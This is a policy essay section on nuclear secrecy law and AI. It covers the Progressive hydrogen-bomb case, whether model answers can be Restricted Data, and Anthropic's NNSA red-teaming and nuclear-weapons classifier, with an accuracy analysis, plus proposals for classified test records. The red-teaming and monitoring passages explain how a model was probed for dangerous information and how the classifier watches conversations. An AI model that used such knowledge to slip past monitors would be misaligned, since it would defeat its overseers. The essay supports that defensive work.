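
### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known test of the act concerned an article in *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no clearance and little scientific training, spent six months interviewing people and reading public sources to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works. He thought citizens needed this knowledge to have informed opinions about nuclear weapons. In February 1979 the magazine asked the Energy Department to check the article for accuracy. The department instead offered to help rewrite the parts it considered Restricted Data. The editors refused, and the government sued.

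In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government argued that it could restrict even publicly available facts if someone combined them into something that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. The defendants replied that any diligent person could find the information, and that the First Amendment did not let the government stop publication based on conjecture. After reading written testimony from experts on both sides, Judge Robert Warren concluded that the article contained vital concepts that were not public. He thought it could help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb also takes a large industry and many skilled people.

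On March 26, Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the disputed passages while the case continued. He relied on what he called the "disparity of risk": wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously harm press freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly ruling against the government might help bring about a nuclear war. Like the flu board's reasoning in 2011, this argument could justify almost any secrecy.

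A researcher then found two weapons laboratory reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government had declassified them by mistake and admitted that one revealed all three concepts it had called the essential secret of the bomb. In June, Warren ruled in the same case that the mistake had not legally put the reports in the public domain. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read them.

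In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from a computer programmer who had deduced a similar design from public sources. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc.* The order had stopped the magazine from publishing the article for about six months but had not kept the design secret.

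No appeals court ruled on Warren's order, so it remains unsettled whether the government can constitutionally use the act to stop a private person from publishing a weapon design assembled from public sources.

The lawsuit may have made the article more useful to a weapons program. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's testimony had effectively confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct, which outsiders could not otherwise have known. The Energy Department's rules now forbid people with access to Restricted Data to confirm the accuracy of such material when it appears in public. A clearinghouse that publishes a record of a model's dangerous answer faces the same difficulty, because the record can confirm that the answer was right.

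### Restricted Data in a model's answers

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model that outputs instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it only combined public sources, as Morland did. If the model runs on a company's own servers, the company can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be restricted. If the model is freely downloadable, its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) might themselves be restricted, because users could extract the information from them.

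Criminal penalties under the act require an intent to harm the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to harm it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risks could help prove that the developer had reason to believe this. This could discourage developers from warning the public.

They see a "high chance" of liability for nuclear information that a model assembled from public sources. That estimate seems too confident because it relies heavily on a preliminary ruling that no higher court reviewed. A developer could also argue that its model's answer was not yet classified if the secretary of energy had not made the written decision that the department's rules require for private information.

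Suppose an employee without a clearance tests a new model, and it produces what looks like part of a weapon design. The employee cannot tell whether the design is right, and showing it to colleagues would spread it. Energy Department rules require the company to get the department's review before publishing the answer. If the company reports the answer to a federal clearinghouse and no existing guide covers it, the department has up to 90 days to decide whether it is Restricted Data. Until then, the clearinghouse must treat it as at least secret. The secretary or deputy secretary would presumably also have to sign the decision, since a private company's model generated the answer.

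A developer that sent the model's complete answer to a state agency might give Restricted Data to officials who lack clearances. California requires "a short and plain statement," which would let the developer report the event without including the weapon design.

Zhang and Henderson recommend that the government publish clear thresholds and a process for such tests. They argue that informal conversations may work for a few large companies, but that smaller developers will eventually build models that raise the same questions.

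### Anthropic's tests with the nuclear security agency

Anthropic involved the government before it had an incident to report. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning that NNSA specialists tried to draw dangerous information out of the model. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

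After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about building weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's team. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless.

NNSA could not reveal some of what it knew, and Anthropic did not want to hand over users' conversations. They therefore tested the classifier with more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the process.

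The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and did not flag any harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since all the errors were missed weapons prompts, dividing the overall error rate (3.8%) by the miss rate for weapons prompts (5.2%) gives the share of weapons prompts in the test, about 73%. With 300 prompts, that would be about 220 weapons prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

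Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the prompts were a random sample of harmless conversations, a classifier with a false alarm rate of almost 4% could plausibly flag none of them. If a batch contained 100,000 harmless nuclear conversations and ten harmful ones, even a 1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms alongside nine or ten correct ones. The published results may also be too favorable if Anthropic measured them on prompts it had already used to improve the classifier.

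Anthropic then applied the classifier to a share of Claude's real conversations. It wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news, but a second tool that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly labeled them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

Outsiders can study this method and redo the arithmetic. But Anthropic's account omits the list of warning signs, the test prompts and what NNSA learned about Claude's nuclear knowledge, so outsiders cannot check whether the prompts resembled what people in a real weapons program would ask. Trying prompts on Claude would also reveal little, because the classifier monitors only some conversations and a flagged user may not notice anything. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, so other developers may learn more than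 the public does.

The missing red-teaming results would help readers judge the main criticism of the project. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. But Morland worked out much of a hydrogen bomb's design without access to those secrets, so it matters more whether Claude can combine public facts as he did. NNSA's specialists may know, but the only clue for readers without clearances is Anthropic's decision to build a classifier.

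### Classified benchmarks in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that extended the federal government's secret testing to hacking. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced hacking abilities, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). This process is meant to determine which systems count as "covered frontier models".

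Developers could train their models on the test questions if they were public, which is a good reason to keep the questions secret but not the scores. The government could publish a score, such as seven of ten simulated attacks completed, without revealing any of the methods. If it classifies the scores too, outsiders cannot compare models or tell whether officials treat companies equally. The NSA's role creates the same conflict of interest here as in the review of software flaws.

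DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a national security memo, also from June, directed agencies to form closer partnerships with AI companies and to protect frontier models from foreign adversaries. Closer partnerships could give government testers better access to models. They could also bring more test results under classification, because information that a company produces for the government can meet the order's ownership condition.

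### Researchers without clearances

Clearance requirements exclude many people who could find mistakes in an incident record. An independent safety researcher might be the leading expert on a model's behavior and still have no need to know, because the research is not government work. The order allows agencies to waive the need to know for historians but has no similar exception for safety researchers. Adding one would be a modest change, since those researchers would still need clearances.

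A clearance also restricts what its holder can disclose. Morland and his editors refused clearances because the required agreements would have limited what they could write. Their lawyers accepted clearances and were then forbidden to tell their clients what they had learned in closed hearings. An AI researcher with a clearance could check the government's claims about a model but might need permission to publish the findings.

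The same division can occur inside an AI company. A manager with a clearance might learn that a model had revealed part of a weapon design but be unable to tell the engineers which answers to block. NNSA avoided this problem by giving Anthropic's team a version of its warning signs that the team could use. A clearinghouse would need to set aside time to prepare such versions after every serious incident.

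The order lets agencies share classified information with foreign governments under certain conditions, but it offers no comparable route for foreign universities or software companies. In an emergency, an agency may tell people without clearances what they need to know to respond to an imminent threat to life. This exception could help a foreign hospital during an attack, but it would not cover a researcher trying to prevent future attacks.

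Under the order, classified information stays classified even after an unauthorized disclosure, so officials may be unable to discuss a detail that has already appeared in a newspaper.

### Details with lasting danger and little public value

These drawbacks are easier to justify for weapon designs than for most hazardous details, because nobody can change the physics that makes a bomb work. In 1979, about 26 years after the first US test, only five countries had hydrogen bombs. Warren also saw no plausible reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Voters likewise don't need to read a model's instructions for a weapon to form an opinion about whether a company should release the model.

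The Federation of American Scientists made a similar argument to the court. It urged the magazine and the government to settle out of court. It also predicted the same conflict over other technologies, such as genetic engineering, that might reveal means of destruction nobody should publish and also raise policy issues the public badly needed to discuss.

But technical details can also be evidence. Morland's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that the government's secrecy did not work, and a correct design by an outsider was the best proof. If a developer denies that its model is dangerous, the model's answer in a test is also the best evidence against that denial. Someone independent of both the developer and the testing agency needs to see that answer, but the public does not.

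### A public summary with a classified annex

When only a small part of a document is classified, the executive order already calls for officials to put that part in a classified addendum whenever practicable. The Energy Department's rules recommend the same for Restricted Data when it is important to give the public as much information as possible.

For an invented test in which a model revealed part of a nuclear weapon design, the record could be divided like this:

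| Information | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date, developer, model version and type of test | Public summary | It would not help anyone build a weapon |
| Ignored warnings and failed safeguards | Public summary | The order forbids classification to hide errors |
| What the developer changed afterwards | Public summary | Customers need it to decide whether to use the model |
| The prompts and the model's answers | Annex | They could give a reader the design |
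| Experts' notes on which answers were correct | Annex | They would correct the model's mistakes and confirm the rest |
| The reason for the annex and its next review date | Public summary | They help outsiders challenge the secrecy |

The wording of the summary would depend on whether people can still get the answers. If the developer has blocked them on its own servers, the summary can state plainly that the model revealed restricted information. If anyone can download the model, that statement would help someone trying to build a weapon decide which model to trust, so the summary could instead state that testers found a serious nuclear risk, without confirming that any particular answer was correct.

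Officials should write the public summary first, from unclassified material. Anyone who paraphrases a classified passage must carry its restrictions into the new document, so one paraphrased sentence could make the summary classified. Officials should also check the finished record as a whole, because the order allows them to classify a combination of harmless facts if it reveals something the separate facts do not.

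The public summary could still be misleading, and readers without access to the annex would be unable to tell. To prevent this, the clearinghouse could ask at least two experts with clearances, who work for neither the testing agency nor the developer, to read the whole record. They could then sign a public statement that the annex contains nothing that contradicts the summary or would substantially change its conclusions, much as the investigators of the Hugging Face breach did for OpenAI's redactions. Since Restricted Data is not declassified automatically, the same experts could check the annex every few years and propose that the department declassify any passage that has become common knowledge.
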